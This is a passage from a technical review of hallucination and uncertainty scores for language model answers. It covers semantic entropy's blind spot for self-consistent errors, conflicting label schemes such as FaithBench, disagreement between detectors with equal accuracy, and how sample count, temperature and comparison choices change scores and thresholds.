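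Semantic entropy targets a narrower class of errors than its use in hallucination detection suggests. Farquhar and colleagues designed it for *confabulations*, claims that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes wrongly answers KRAS G12D. They exclude errors that a model learned from bad training data and gives consistently, and they consider it unhelpful to group these with confabulations under one name.

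Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this exclusion matters. They sampled 15 extra answers to each question and called an error *self-consistent* if all 15 meant the same as the model's main answer. For each of four models and two question sets, they built one test set in which every error was self-consistent and another in which every error varied. Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 on the varying errors, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on the self-consistent ones. The low AUROC follows almost from the definition of semantic entropy, since a self-consistent error has an entropy at or near zero and a correct answer can hardly score lower.

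A fact-checking score should catch these errors, but a source-entailment score applies only when the user supplies a text. A self-assessment score should rise too, but only if the model rates an answer it always gives as probably wrong. P(True) had an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.75 on the self-consistent errors. Probes on the model's hidden states reached 0.75 to 0.86 when Tan and colleagues trained and tested them on the same question set, and adding a probe on a second model raised this to between 0.81 and 0.93. A second model helps because models tend to repeat different falsehoods. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

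*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a similar weakness on TruthfulQA's common misconceptions. Wrong answers had slightly higher average semantic entropy than right ones (0.115 against 0.060), which is the expected direction, unlike in Cherif's test of small models. But semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for trained probes.

**One of several right answers.** A model that knows about deserts can name many animals that live in one. If it gives N of them equal probability, each has a probability of 1/N, and the negative log-likelihood of any one of them is

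$$U_{\text{NLL}} = -\ln \frac{1}{N} = \ln N$$

With 20 animals, a good answer scores 3.0 nats. The semantic entropy of the model's answers is also 3.0 nats, because each animal is a different meaning. Fact-checking and self-assessment scores should both stay low.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tests this with 539 sets of three matched questions. In each set, one question has a single right answer, one has several, and one is too vague to answer without clarification. The paper compares 16 scores on five models by their *prediction rejection ratio*, which measures how much discarding the highest-scoring answers first improves the remaining ones. A ratio of 0 is no better than discarding at random, and 1 is perfect. When questions had several right answers instead of one, the average ratio fell from 0.59 to 0.43 for semantic entropy and from 0.58 to 0.42 for sequence probability. Stated confidence,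 which in principle should not be affected, fell furthest, from 0.61 to 0.26, though it remained competitive for GPT-4.1 and collapsed for Llama 3.3 70B.

Vague questions had the opposite effect. The models almost never asked for clarification. They settled on one interpretation and answered it consistently, so their scores were lower than for ordinary wrong answers. A good answer to an open question can therefore get a higher consistency score than an answer based on an arbitrary reading of a vague question.

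Some ordinary test questions have this ambiguity. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) give the example of the most common type of rock in Earth's crust, which is granite in the continents and mafic rock under the oceans. They estimate that about 16% of the questions in TriviaQA, a standard test for these scores, are ambiguous. The error rate rose with semantic entropy when questions had little ambiguity, but was similar at low and high entropy when they were very ambiguous.

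*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a collection of summaries with human labels, gives the example of a passage that claims water has a smell. A summary that repeats the claim is faithful but false. Its source-entailment score should be low, as should its consistency score if the model copies the claim each time, but its fact-checking score should be high. If the summary says water is odorless, the source-entailment score should be high and the fact-checking score low, as with "Paris" and the document about Mars. No summary that says whether water smells can score low on both. Bang and colleagues therefore recommend deciding whether the application needs adherence to the input or factual accuracy.

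In Bang and colleagues' example, the user asks about "Storyhouse", a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist, and the model confidently calls it a well-known shop with unique collections of novels. If the model also invents an address or an opening year, those details will probably vary between answers and raise the consistency score. The vaguer claim that Storyhouse is a bookshop may appear in every answer, because the user's question already contains it.

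An encyclopedia has no entry for the shop Storyhouse, so a fact-checking score based on entailment should rise, but one based on contradiction should not. A self-assessment score should rise only if the model detects that it has no information about the shop.

The table shows whether each score should rise, assuming that the self-assessment prompt is about truth.

| Answer | Consistency | Source entailment | Fact-checking | Self-assessment |
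|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, but absent from the source | No, unless omissions count as disagreement | Yes | No | No |
| False, and repeated every time | No | No source to check | Yes | Yes, but it often doesn't |
| One of several right answers | Yes | No source to check | No | No, but it sometimes does |
| Faithful to a wrong source | No | No | Yes | Yes, if the model knows better |
| Confident, about something that doesn't exist | Yes, for details that vary | No source to check | Yes, if missing evidence counts | Yes, if the model recognises the gap |

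Fact-checking gives the opposite result from source entailment in both rows that have a source, and from consistency in three of the five rows. The table already assumes a perfect entailment model and a perfect encyclopedia, so better components would not remove these disagreements.

### Three internal-state scores on five faults

The hidden score that caught irrelevant answers but ran backwards on incoherent ones comes from a wider experiment. Yeats and colleagues varied five properties of an answer separately and tested three scores on each. For an answer with m tokens, two of the scores use the eigenvalues λ of the matrix of dot products between the tokens' hidden states:

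$$\text{hidden score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ln \lambda_i \qquad \text{matrix entropy} = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} q_i \ln q_i, \quad q_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

Both are meant to be higher when the hidden states are more spread out. The third, the *attention score*, averages the logarithms of the attention weights from each token to itself, so it moves in the opposite direction from Agnimo and colleagues' AttentionScore.

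The starting point was a correct sentence such as "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438." Yeats and colleagues then altered it in one of five ways, at up to three levels of severity. At the most severe level, the changes were:

- correctness: in the multiplication questions, they shifted the number by 100 to 999
- confidence: they inserted the word "not" before the number
- relevance: they paired the answer with a question from another subject
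- coherence: they repeated the sentence four times, with a wrong number each time except the last
- completeness: they cut the sentence off after 70% of its length

These are the AUROCs at that level, with multiplication, history and counting questions mixed together:

| Score | Incorrect | Underconfident | Irrelevant | Incoherent | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden score | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.83 |
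| Matrix entropy | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| Attention score | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.83 |

All three scores are much better at detecting irrelevant answers than wrong ones. The hidden and attention scores rank incoherent answers almost entirely backwards, while matrix entropy ranks them almost perfectly. On incomplete answers, matrix entropy's ranking is backwards more often than not, with an AUROC of 0.39 overall and 0.00 on multiplication alone.

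The numbers are also optimistic. Each of the model's 32 layers gives a different score, and Yeats and colleagues report the layer with the highest AUROC in each case. Even at its best layer, the hidden score reached an AUROC of only 0.03 on incoherent answers. The best layer also changes with the fault. The hidden score works best at layer 0 for irrelevant answers and at layer 30 for incorrect ones, but anyone using it as a detector would have to choose a layer before knowing which fault an answer had.

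The underconfidence column doesn't measure hedging, because "The answer is not 2438" is a confident false statement. (The milder levels used "probably" and "maybe".) The incoherent answers are much longer than the correct ones, and the incomplete ones are shorter. Matrix entropy has a maximum of ln m, which grows with length, so part of its apparent sensitivity to incoherence may be sensitivity to length. Agnimo and colleagues include the number of tokens as a baseline in their comparison to check for this kind of effect.

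Yeats and colleagues greatly improved the scores by comparing each answer with six altered copies. They changed the number by 1, 2 or 5 in either direction, and measured how far the original's score lay from the copies' average. For small errors across all three subjects, this raised the hidden score's AUROC from 0.56 to 0.96. The adjusted score measures whether the number fits the question better than nearby numbers do, which is a much more specific property than the spread of the hidden states.

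### Labels have targets too

A score can look good or bad depending on what the people who wrote the labels counted as a hallucination. Most label schemes have two categories, which leaves no obvious place for a true addition such as "the capital of Australia". FaithBench has four:

- *consistent*: the passage supports the summary
- *benign*: clearly a hallucination, but one that world knowledge, common sense or logic supports, so that a reader would accept or welcome it
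- *questionable*: reasonable people may disagree about whether it is a hallucination
- *unwanted*: a clear hallucination that isn't benign, because the passage contradicts it or because it is neither supported nor factual

FaithBench uses "extrinsic" in a third sense, to mean unwanted content that is both unsupported and non-factual. Annotators marked individual spans of text, and each summary received the most severe label among them. From least to most severe, the labels are consistent, benign, questionable and unwanted.

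Bao and colleagues chose difficult material, favouring articles whose summaries popular detectors disagreed on. On these summaries, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a hallucination rate of 49% if only unwanted content counts and 84% if benign and questionable content count too. Including the extra categories moves it from fourth place among ten models to a tie for seventh.

The annotators, most of them specialists in the field, also found the middle categories hard to apply. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.75 for summaries that were either consistent or unwanted. It fell to 0.68 when benign summaries were grouped with consistent ones, and to 0.58 when questionable summaries were a separate category.

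Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, used the labels to build FaithJudge. This method gives a judge model other summaries of the same article, with the annotators' markings, and asks for a verdict on a new summary. The verdicts on 750 summaries were:

| Annotators' label | Judged consistent | Judged inconsistent | Share judged inconsistent |
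|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 176 | 27 | 13% |
| Benign | 50 | 34 | 40% |
| Questionable | 29 | 38 | 57% |
| Unwanted | 74 | 322 | 81% |

FaithJudge flagged 34 of the 84 benign summaries. A strict test of support in the source would flag all of them and a test of truth would flag none, so FaithJudge's verdicts on true additions match neither standard. With a separate "benign" category available, the judge still labelled only 10 of the 84 correctly, marking 51 as consistent and 23 as unwanted.

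Tamber and colleagues exclude benign and questionable summaries when they measure accuracy, because those labels are more ambiguous. The original FaithBench evaluation counted benign summaries as consistent. Doing the same in the table would leave FaithJudge's verdicts unchanged but raise the share of sound summaries it wrongly flags from 13% to 21%. Counting benign summaries as hallucinations, again with the same verdicts, would lower the share of hallucinations it catches from 81% to 74%.

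Labels for long answers can be even further from the ordinary meaning of hallucination. For one HalluLens task, Agnimo and colleagues use a measure that combines the share of claims that are supported with the number of supported claims relative to a quota of 32, and they count an answer as an error if it gets less than 0.5. An answer with ten claims, all supported, gets 0.48 and counts as an error, while an answer with 40 claims, half of them unsupported, gets 0.56 and passes. According to these labels, a score that tracked unsupported claims perfectly would rank the two answers in the wrong order.

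### Is a general warning good enough?

The differences in target may not matter much to a team that only wants to know which answers to review. If most errors trigger all the scores, as the guessed date does, each score can put troublesome answers near the top of the list. A reviewer who opens a flagged answer can then see whether it is false, unsupported or a response to a vague question.

Good evidence supports this view. Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on errors of every kind, including the consistent ones it isn't meant to catch, and it still had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks. They conclude that confabulations make up a large part of the errors models make. In *Why Don't You Know?*, semantic entropy kept a prediction rejection ratio of 0.43 when all three types of question were mixed, which is far better than discarding answers at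 random.

But the result depends on the mix of errors. Suppose that a consistency score has an AUROC of 0.90 on errors that vary and 0.45 on errors that the model repeats, roughly as Tan and colleagues found. If 80 errors vary and 20 repeat, the overall AUROC is

$$0.8 \times 0.90 + 0.2 \times 0.45 = 0.81$$

If a better model makes only 20 varying errors but still makes the same 20 repeated ones, the AUROC falls to 0.68, although the score is computed the same way. Tan and colleagues found a similar pattern across nine Qwen and Llama models. Varying errors became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly.

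The five cases also show that missed errors do more harm than false alarms. A team that sorts answers by a consistency score will waste some time on good answers to open questions. But the repeated falsehood and the faithful summary of a wrong source will be at the bottom of the list, so nobody will check them. Adding a fact-checking score would catch both, but it would miss a true statement that isn't in the source, which matters to a team that needs every sentence in a summary to come from the source.

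Most of the evidence for a general warning also concerns only whether answers are correct. Of the 159 papers that Liang and colleagues surveyed, only 11 evaluate scores against support in the context and only 3 against vague or unanswerable questions. Agnimo and colleagues tested several kinds of hallucination and found that their link with uncertainty was often weak and that the best scores for one kind were often not the best for another.

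A general warning is hardest to justify when software acts on the score without a reviewer. If the model lacks knowledge, the software should look up the answer or decline to give one. If the question is vague, it should ask the user what they mean. If there are several right answers, it can give any one of them. A high score from a consistency method could come from missing knowledge or from several right answers, and a vague question may not raise the score.

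## Do different methods flag the same answers?

A reviewer who switches from one detection method to another may end up reading different answers, even if the two methods are equally accurate. One way to measure this is to compare how the methods order the same answers. *Spearman's rank correlation*, written ρ, replaces every score with its rank and measures how closely the two sets of ranks match. For n answers without ties, where d is the difference between an answer's two ranks,

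$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

*Kendall's τ* compares answers two at a time:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Both measures are 1 when the orders are identical, −1 when they are reversed, and around 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose one method scores four answers 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, and another scores the same answers 12, 30, 5 and 2 nats. The difference in units doesn't affect either measure, because both use only the order of the scores. Only the top two answers change places, so ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Five of the six pairs are in the same order, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

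### Equal accuracy without agreement

Suppose that 20 of 100 answers are hallucinated. Detectors A and B each flag 15 answers, of which 12 are hallucinated and 3 are false alarms. Each is right about 89 of the 100 answers, but they have only 4 of the 20 hallucinated answers in common:

| Hallucinated answers | B flags | B misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| A misses | 8 | 0 | 8 |
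| Total | 12 | 8 | 20 |

A team that replaces detector A with detector B catches eight hallucinations it used to miss and misses eight it used to catch, but its accuracy figures don't change. Two detectors with these figures could share anywhere from 4 to 12 catches, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to the overlap.

The percentage of answers on which two detectors agree can also mislead. If A and B raise their false alarms on different answers, they give the same verdict on 78 of the 100. But two detectors that each flagged 15 answers at random would agree on about 74.5, mostly because both would leave most answers alone. *Cohen's κ* corrects for this. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement expected by chance,

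$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.78 - 0.745}{1 - 0.745} \approx 0.14$$

A κ of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

In *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026), Llama 3 8B answered 500 TriviaQA questions and hallucinated on 205 of them. A consistency score based on contradictions between repeated answers had an AUROC of 0.81, and P(True) had one of 0.79. Chauhan set each method's threshold to maximize the difference between the share of hallucinated answers flagged and the share of sound answers flagged. Of the 205 hallucinated answers, the consistency score flagged 142 and P(True) flagged 147. Both methods flagged 119, the consistency score alone flagged 23, P(True) alone flagged 28, and neither flagged 35.

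Chauhan's measure of disagreement is the share of hallucinated answers that exactly one of the two methods flags:

$$C_H = \frac{\text{flagged by A only} + \text{flagged by B only}}{\text{all hallucinated answers}} = \frac{23 + 28}{205} \approx 0.25$$

For the invented detectors it would be 16/20, or 0.80. The real pair agrees much more closely than that. If the consistency score and P(True) had caught the same numbers of hallucinations independently of each other, they would have disagreed on about 85 answers instead of 51, and about 18 hallucinations would have escaped both methods instead of 35. They therefore miss many of the same hallucinations. Their false alarms overlap less. Chauhan's counts imply that the consistency score flagged 58 of the 295 sound answers and P(True) flagged 64, with only 29 in common.

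### Disagreement across twelve tests

Chauhan repeated the measurement with three models and four sets of questions. HaluEval tests hallucination detection, SelfAware has questions with no known answer, and PopQA has questions about people and things of varying fame. For each combination of model and question set, Chauhan picked the method with the highest AUROC from each of three types: consistency scores, scores based on token probabilities (including P(True)), and judge models. The table shows the share of hallucinated answers on which each pair of methods disagreed.

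| Questions | Model | Consistency and probability | Consistency and judge | Probability and judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B | 25% | 23% | 24% |
| TriviaQA | GPT-4o | 31% | 31% | 20% |
| TriviaQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21% | 50% | 57% |
| HaluEval | Llama 3 8B | 33% | 28% | 35% |
| HaluEval | GPT-4o | 21% | 24% | 14% |
| HaluEval | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 26% | 41% |
| SelfAware | Llama 3 8B | 31% | 32% | 11% |
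| SelfAware | GPT-4o | 29% | 4% | 33% |
| SelfAware | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 5% | 33% |
| PopQA | Llama 3 8B | 35% | 29% | 32% |
| PopQA | GPT-4o | 31% | 52% | 51% |
| PopQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26% | 39% | 41% |

Of the 36 percentages, 29 are between 20% and 50%. Some of the figures are imprecise. Gemini gave only 84 hallucinated answers on TriviaQA, for example, so its 57% could be off by about 10 percentage points either way. The labels are also crude. Except on SelfAware, Chauhan judged an answer by whether it contained the reference answer's text, so a right answer in different words could be marked incorrect.

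The lowest disagreement rates can reflect hallucinations that both methods missed. On SelfAware, the best consistency score for GPT-4o, which checks whether repeated answers match exactly, gave every answer the same score and so flagged none. The judge disagreed with it on only 4% of the hallucinated answers, so the judge also missed the other 96%. Both methods had an AUROC close to 0.5.

High disagreement is equally ambiguous, because it can come from two methods that catch different errors or from one that catches far fewer. Chauhan separates these cases by sorting answers into four groups according to which scores raise a warning:

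- *confabulation*: both the consistency score and the probability score warn
- *drift*: only the consistency score warns, because the model gives a different answer each time with high probability
- *knotted*: only the probability score warns, because the model repeats an answer to which it gives a low probability
- *entrenched*: neither warns, because the model repeats an answer to which it gives a high probability

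The consistency and probability scores can disagree only on drift and knotted answers, because that is how Chauhan defines the groups. The judge provides a better test because the definitions don't use its verdicts. For Llama 3 8B on PopQA, 72% of the disagreements between the consistency score and the judge were on knotted or entrenched answers, where the judge flagged a hallucination that the consistency score missed.

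But for GPT-4o on the same questions, 70% of the disagreements were on confabulations. The consistency score flags every confabulation by definition, so the judge must have missed these answers. Chauhan instead interprets them as a case where consistency cannot help and an independent judge can. The judge also missed the answers in about 80% of the disagreements for Gemini on TriviaQA. Much of the highest disagreement in the table therefore comes from judges missing answers that both other methods flagged.

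The misses on entrenched answers fit Tan and colleagues' results on errors that a model repeats. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) reports the same pattern but warns that it is partly circular, because agreement between answers is used both to define the groups and to compute the score. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) argues that any method without outside knowledge can miss such errors, because it measures only how confident or consistent the model is.

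### Agreement from flagging everything

The largest comparison of different kinds of metric is by Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*. It covers 37 language models from five families, with between 125 million and 70 billion parameters, and six types of metric:

- word overlap with a reference answer or source text
- similarity in meaning to a reference or source, including K-BertScore, which compares the answer with the source
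- UniEval, a set of trained evaluators for consistency and groundedness
- Q², which turns an answer into questions and checks whether the source gives the same replies
- classifiers, namely Critic, an NLI model trained on dialogue, and a judge model labelled "GPT-4"
- an ensemble that combines five of the other scores

The study used four datasets. Begin and HaluEval come with labelled responses, and the models wrote new responses for FaithDial (conversations based on a source text) and TruthfulQA. The Spearman correlations between metrics were mostly weak or absent, and UniEval's consistency score had a moderate negative correlation with the judge on Begin. K-BertScore and Q² had a mild positive correlation on every dataset. The metrics agreed substantially on only one part of Begin, a set of conversations based on Wikipedia.

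Critic and the judge were almost equally accurate but often disagreed on CMU, another part of Begin, which consists of conversations about films. Critic labelled 82% of the 2,950 responses correctly and the judge 83%. Critic labelled 2,843 of the responses hallucinated and the judge only 2,159, so they must have disagreed on at least 684, or 23%.

UniEval's consistency score was also correct on about 83% of these responses, because it labelled all but one of them hallucinated. Flagging every response would have done just as well, since about 83% were hallucinated. K-BertScore also flagged almost every response, and the two metrics made the same correct predictions on more than 80% of them. Kulkarni and colleagues call this a mirage. When most responses are hallucinated, two metrics that flag nearly all of them will agree with each other and with better methods, even if neither can tell a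 hallucinated response from a sound one.

Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that these metrics capture hallucination only to a limited extent, but their choice of thresholds may partly explain this result. For each continuous score, they chose the threshold that gave the best weighted F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of cases caught. Chauhan tested thresholds chosen by a similar measure, and in all six tests on HaluEval and SelfAware, where at least two-thirds of the answers were hallucinated, the best threshold flagged every answer. Any two scores with such thresholds would agree on every answer. The rate at which two methods agree is therefore hard to interpret without the base rate of hallucination and the number of answers each method flagged.

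Metrics can also give a whole model opposite ratings. Kulkarni and colleagues found that Google's Gemma 1 and 1.1 models scored poorly on K-BertScore but well with Critic and the judge. When they read the responses, they found that the models often declined to answer. A refusal has little in common with the source text, so its similarity score is low, but it also makes no false claim for a classifier to flag.

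The metrics agreed more about groups of models than about individual answers. On TruthfulQA, all nine metrics that Kulkarni and colleagues tested showed a statistically significant difference between base models and versions trained to follow instructions, and seven of the nine did on FaithDial. Two metrics can therefore detect the same large difference between groups of models even if they disagree about many individual answers. The metrics were less consistent about model size. Only the judge's scores improved significantly with size on both datasets, while K-BertScore's sometimes got worse.

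The study's models and judge date from 2024 or earlier, and the judge labeled "GPT-4" is actually GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model. The prompt also tells the judge to mark an answer as hallucinated if it adds anything to the reference, even something consistent with it. The accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence about current judges, but the problem with agreement at high base rates comes from arithmetic and doesn't depend on the models.

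A newer study suggests that better judges have not removed the disagreement. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, alongside word-overlap measures and an NLI model. One person labelled 900 answers by three small models as factually correct or not, and a second person independently labelled 300 of them. The two people's labels had a κ of 0.81. The automatic methods agreed substantially less with the first person's labels, and they also disagreed substantially with each other. Part of the gap between the judges and the human labels comes from what the judges were asked to assess. Most came closer to the human labels when the prompt asked about factual correctness instead of support in the reference answer.

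### The best method changes with the task

A team could avoid some of this disagreement by choosing the method with the best test results, if those results also held for its own task. Agnimo and colleagues tested whether such results hold across tasks and models, using 46 uncertainty scores, four tasks and three models from 2023 (Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2). They ranked the scores by AUROC for each of the twelve combinations of task and model, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ.

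When the model stayed the same and the task changed, the average τ was between 0.09 and 0.13. At that level, a score that beats another on one task also beats it on a different task about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the task stayed the same and the model changed, τ was 0.71 for long answers (about 86% of pairs of scores in the same order), 0.66 for short answers (83%), 0.34 for answers based on supplied passages (67%) and 0.30 for questions about things that don't exist (65%).

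The seven scores with the best average AUROC show how large the changes are. The numbers below are averages over the three models. Eccentricity here uses contradictions between sampled answers, and token count is the answer-length baseline.

| Score | Supplied passages | Short answers | Long answers | Nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum Sequence Probability (MSP) | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
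| Claim-Conditioned Probability (CCP) | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| CocoaMSP | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| SentenceSAR | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| AttentionScore | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Token count | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Eccentricity | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.48 |

Eccentricity is the best of the seven methods on short and long answers and the worst on the other two tasks, where its AUROC is below 0.5. A team that chose it for its results on trivia questions and then used it on summaries would do worse than guessing. The tasks also define errors differently; on questions about nonexistent things, for example, the error is failing to reject the false premise. The low τ therefore reflects differences in what counts as an error as well as in the kind of text.

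A method's performance also depends on which model wrote the answers, particularly when the answers are based on supplied passages. MSP had an AUROC of 0.76 on Mistral's answers but 0.53 on the smaller Llama model's. P(True) had an AUROC of 0.63 on the larger Llama model's answers and below 0.5 on the other two models'. Token count was the best signal for the larger Llama model, with an AUROC of 0.75.

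Poor results were more consistent than good ones. Mahalanobis distance and its relative version were each among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 combinations. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that a hallucinated answer need not look unusual in the model's hidden states, because the same model produced it. A test on one task may therefore be more useful for ruling out methods than for choosing the best one.

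### Methods that do agree

Some methods rank answers similarly. Agnimo and colleagues computed Spearman's ρ between each pair of the seven scores in the table, averaged it over the twelve combinations, and found three clusters. The largest contains MSP, CCP, CocoaMSP and, more loosely, SentenceSAR. Correlations among the first three were at least 0.78, although these scores are computed differently and have different scales. MSP is the negative log-likelihood of the answer. CCP also uses an NLI model to check whether other likely tokens would change a claim's meaning, and CocoaMSP adjusts MSP according to how much repeated answers differ.

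This is good evidence that scores with different formulas and scales can still rank answers similarly. However, the three scores are not independent, because all of them use the model's token probabilities and CocoaMSP contains MSP. A correlation of 0.78 also leaves room for disagreement. If the scores follow a bell-shaped distribution, about one pair of answers in five is in the opposite order.

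AttentionScore and token count form the second cluster, with a correlation of 0.61. AttentionScore is a sum over tokens, so it tends to grow with length, and the two have nearly the same AUROC on every task in the table. Length helped predict hallucination in the larger Llama model's answers based on supplied passages, where the hallucination rate was 27% in the shortest fifth of answers and 85% in the longest fifth. Among answers of similar length, token count was little better than guessing, with an average AUROC of 0.54 to 0.57. Two scores can therefore agree because both follow answer length, even if neither detects unsupported statements.

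Eccentricity is alone in the third cluster because it correlates only weakly with the other six. Its AUROC on short answers (0.74) is almost the same as CocoaMSP's (0.73), so a team that compared only AUROCs might treat the two as interchangeable.

MSP and CocoaMSP are closer to interchangeable, at least for sorting answers, and MSP takes much less compute. It needs only the token probabilities of one answer, while CocoaMSP also needs repeated answers (ten in this study) and a model to compare them. A team that switches to MSP can expect a broadly similar review queue but has to choose a new threshold, because the two scores have different scales.

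## Do two versions of the same method give comparable scores?

Two scores called "semantic entropy" can be on different scales, because a method's name rarely specifies settings such as the number of sampled answers, the prompt or the judge model. A team that changes only one of these settings may still need a new threshold.

Changing a setting can raise or lower all the scores without reordering the answers, or it can change the order. CocoaMSP is a simple example of the first. It multiplies the negative log-likelihood by the average dissimilarity between answers. According to a comment in LM-Polygraph's code, this average leaves out each answer's comparison with itself, but Agnimo and colleagues found that the code includes it. These comparisons are all zeros, so they lower every score by 20% with five texts and by 10% with ten. A new threshold corrects for this completely. But if a setting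 changes the order, the team will review different answers whatever threshold it picks.

### The number of sampled answers

The maximum count-based semantic entropy for K sampled answers is ln K, which is 1.61 nats for five answers and 3.00 for twenty. If a team tests the method with twenty answers, sets the warning threshold at 2 nats, and then samples only five answers to save money, the method will never trigger a warning, even when all five answers contradict each other.

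Scores below the ceiling also depend on K. Suppose a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, which is an entropy of 0.33 nats. With five samples, the rarer answer is absent 59% of the time, and the score is then 0. With twenty samples, this happens only 12% of the time. Averaged over many runs, the same model scores 0.22 with five samples and 0.30 with twenty.

Dividing by ln K gives every version a maximum of 1, but the score then changes with the number of answers, even when their proportions stay the same. The five answers about Australia's capital, in groups of 3, 1 and 1, had an entropy of 0.95 nats and a normalised score of 0.59. Twenty answers in the same proportions (12, 4 and 4) also have an entropy of 0.95 nats, but their normalised score is 0.95/3.00, or 0.32. A threshold of 0.5 therefore flags the question with five answers but not with twenty.

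Mean pairwise disagreement is less sensitive to K, the number of sampled answers. Its average over many runs is the same for any K, because the chance that two answers disagree doesn't depend on how many are sampled. Fewer samples only make individual scores noisier.

The ceiling also helps to identify which formula lies behind a published score, such as the semantic entropies above 100 that Huang and colleagues plot. A count-based score could reach 100 only with at least e^100 samples, or about 10^43. Their appendix instead defines semantic entropy using the probability that the model gives to each meaning:

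$$U_{\text{SE}}(x) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\ln P(c(y) \mid x)\right]$$

Here c(y) is the meaning of a sampled answer y. The score has no fixed upper limit, because a meaning can have an arbitrarily small probability. For example, a reply of 145 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a negative log-likelihood of just over 100. If a question produces only such replies, and they all differ in meaning, its score can exceed 100.

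Using token probabilities doesn't always remove the ceiling. Agnimo and colleagues also weight meanings by probability, but they rescale the weights to add up to 1 over ten samples, which brings back the ceiling of 2.30. A semantic entropy of 2.2 is therefore close to the maximum in their study but could be unremarkable in Huang and colleagues' study.

### Temperature

*Temperature* is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. At temperature T, the model raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A higher temperature shifts probability from the most likely tokens to the less likely ones.

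Suppose a model answers a question about Australia's capital with a single token, and at temperature 1 the probabilities are 0.6 for "Canberra" and 0.2 each for "Sydney" and "Melbourne". At temperature 0.5 they become 0.82, 0.09 and 0.09, and at 1.5 they become 0.51, 0.25 and 0.25. The entropy rises from 0.60 nats at temperature 0.5 to 0.95 at 1 and 1.03 at 1.5, although the model itself is the same.

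If temperature moved every question's score in step, it would be a shift in level only. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that it can also affect how well a method works. They use the *rank-calibration error*, which measures how far a score departs from the rule that a higher score should go with lower average correctness. An error of 0 means that the rule always holds. These are the errors for GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, with correctness measured by word overlap:

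| Score | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.041 | 0.038 | 0.034 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.050 | 0.059 | 0.104 |
| Deg | 0.210 | 0.126 | 0.059 |

Semantic entropy is much better than Deg at the lowest temperature and worse at the highest. The same reversal occurs with a Llama 2 chat model between temperatures 0.6 and 1.0. Huang and colleagues correctly emphasise that the negative log-likelihood stays in first place throughout, but a team choosing between semantic entropy and Deg would make opposite choices depending on the temperature it tested. Temperature also changes the answers being scored, so not all of the effect comes from the scores themselves.

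### Deciding whether two answers agree

One mistaken comparison can change a score a lot when there are few samples. If the NLI model fails to match one of the three Canberra answers with the other two, the group sizes become 2, 1, 1 and 1, and the count-based entropy rises from 0.95 to 1.33 nats.

The choice of comparison can also reverse a method's strengths. Agnimo and colleagues computed eccentricity from the same ten samples in three ways. Two used an NLI model, one based on entailment and the other on the absence of contradiction. The third used *Jaccard similarity*, the number of words two answers share divided by the number of distinct words in both. The AUROCs for the larger Llama model were:

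| Comparison | Supplied passages | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| No contradiction | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Shared words | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The version of eccentricity that works best on long answers is the worst of the three on supplied passages, where it does worse than guessing. The version based on shared words shows the opposite pattern. A paper that reports only "eccentricity" could be describing any of the three versions.

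### Splitting an answer into claims

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) describes methods for long answers as three steps: splitting the answer into sentences or claims, scoring each one, and combining the scores. Each step can be done in several ways, and the language model that extracts the claims can differ from the one that wrote the answer.

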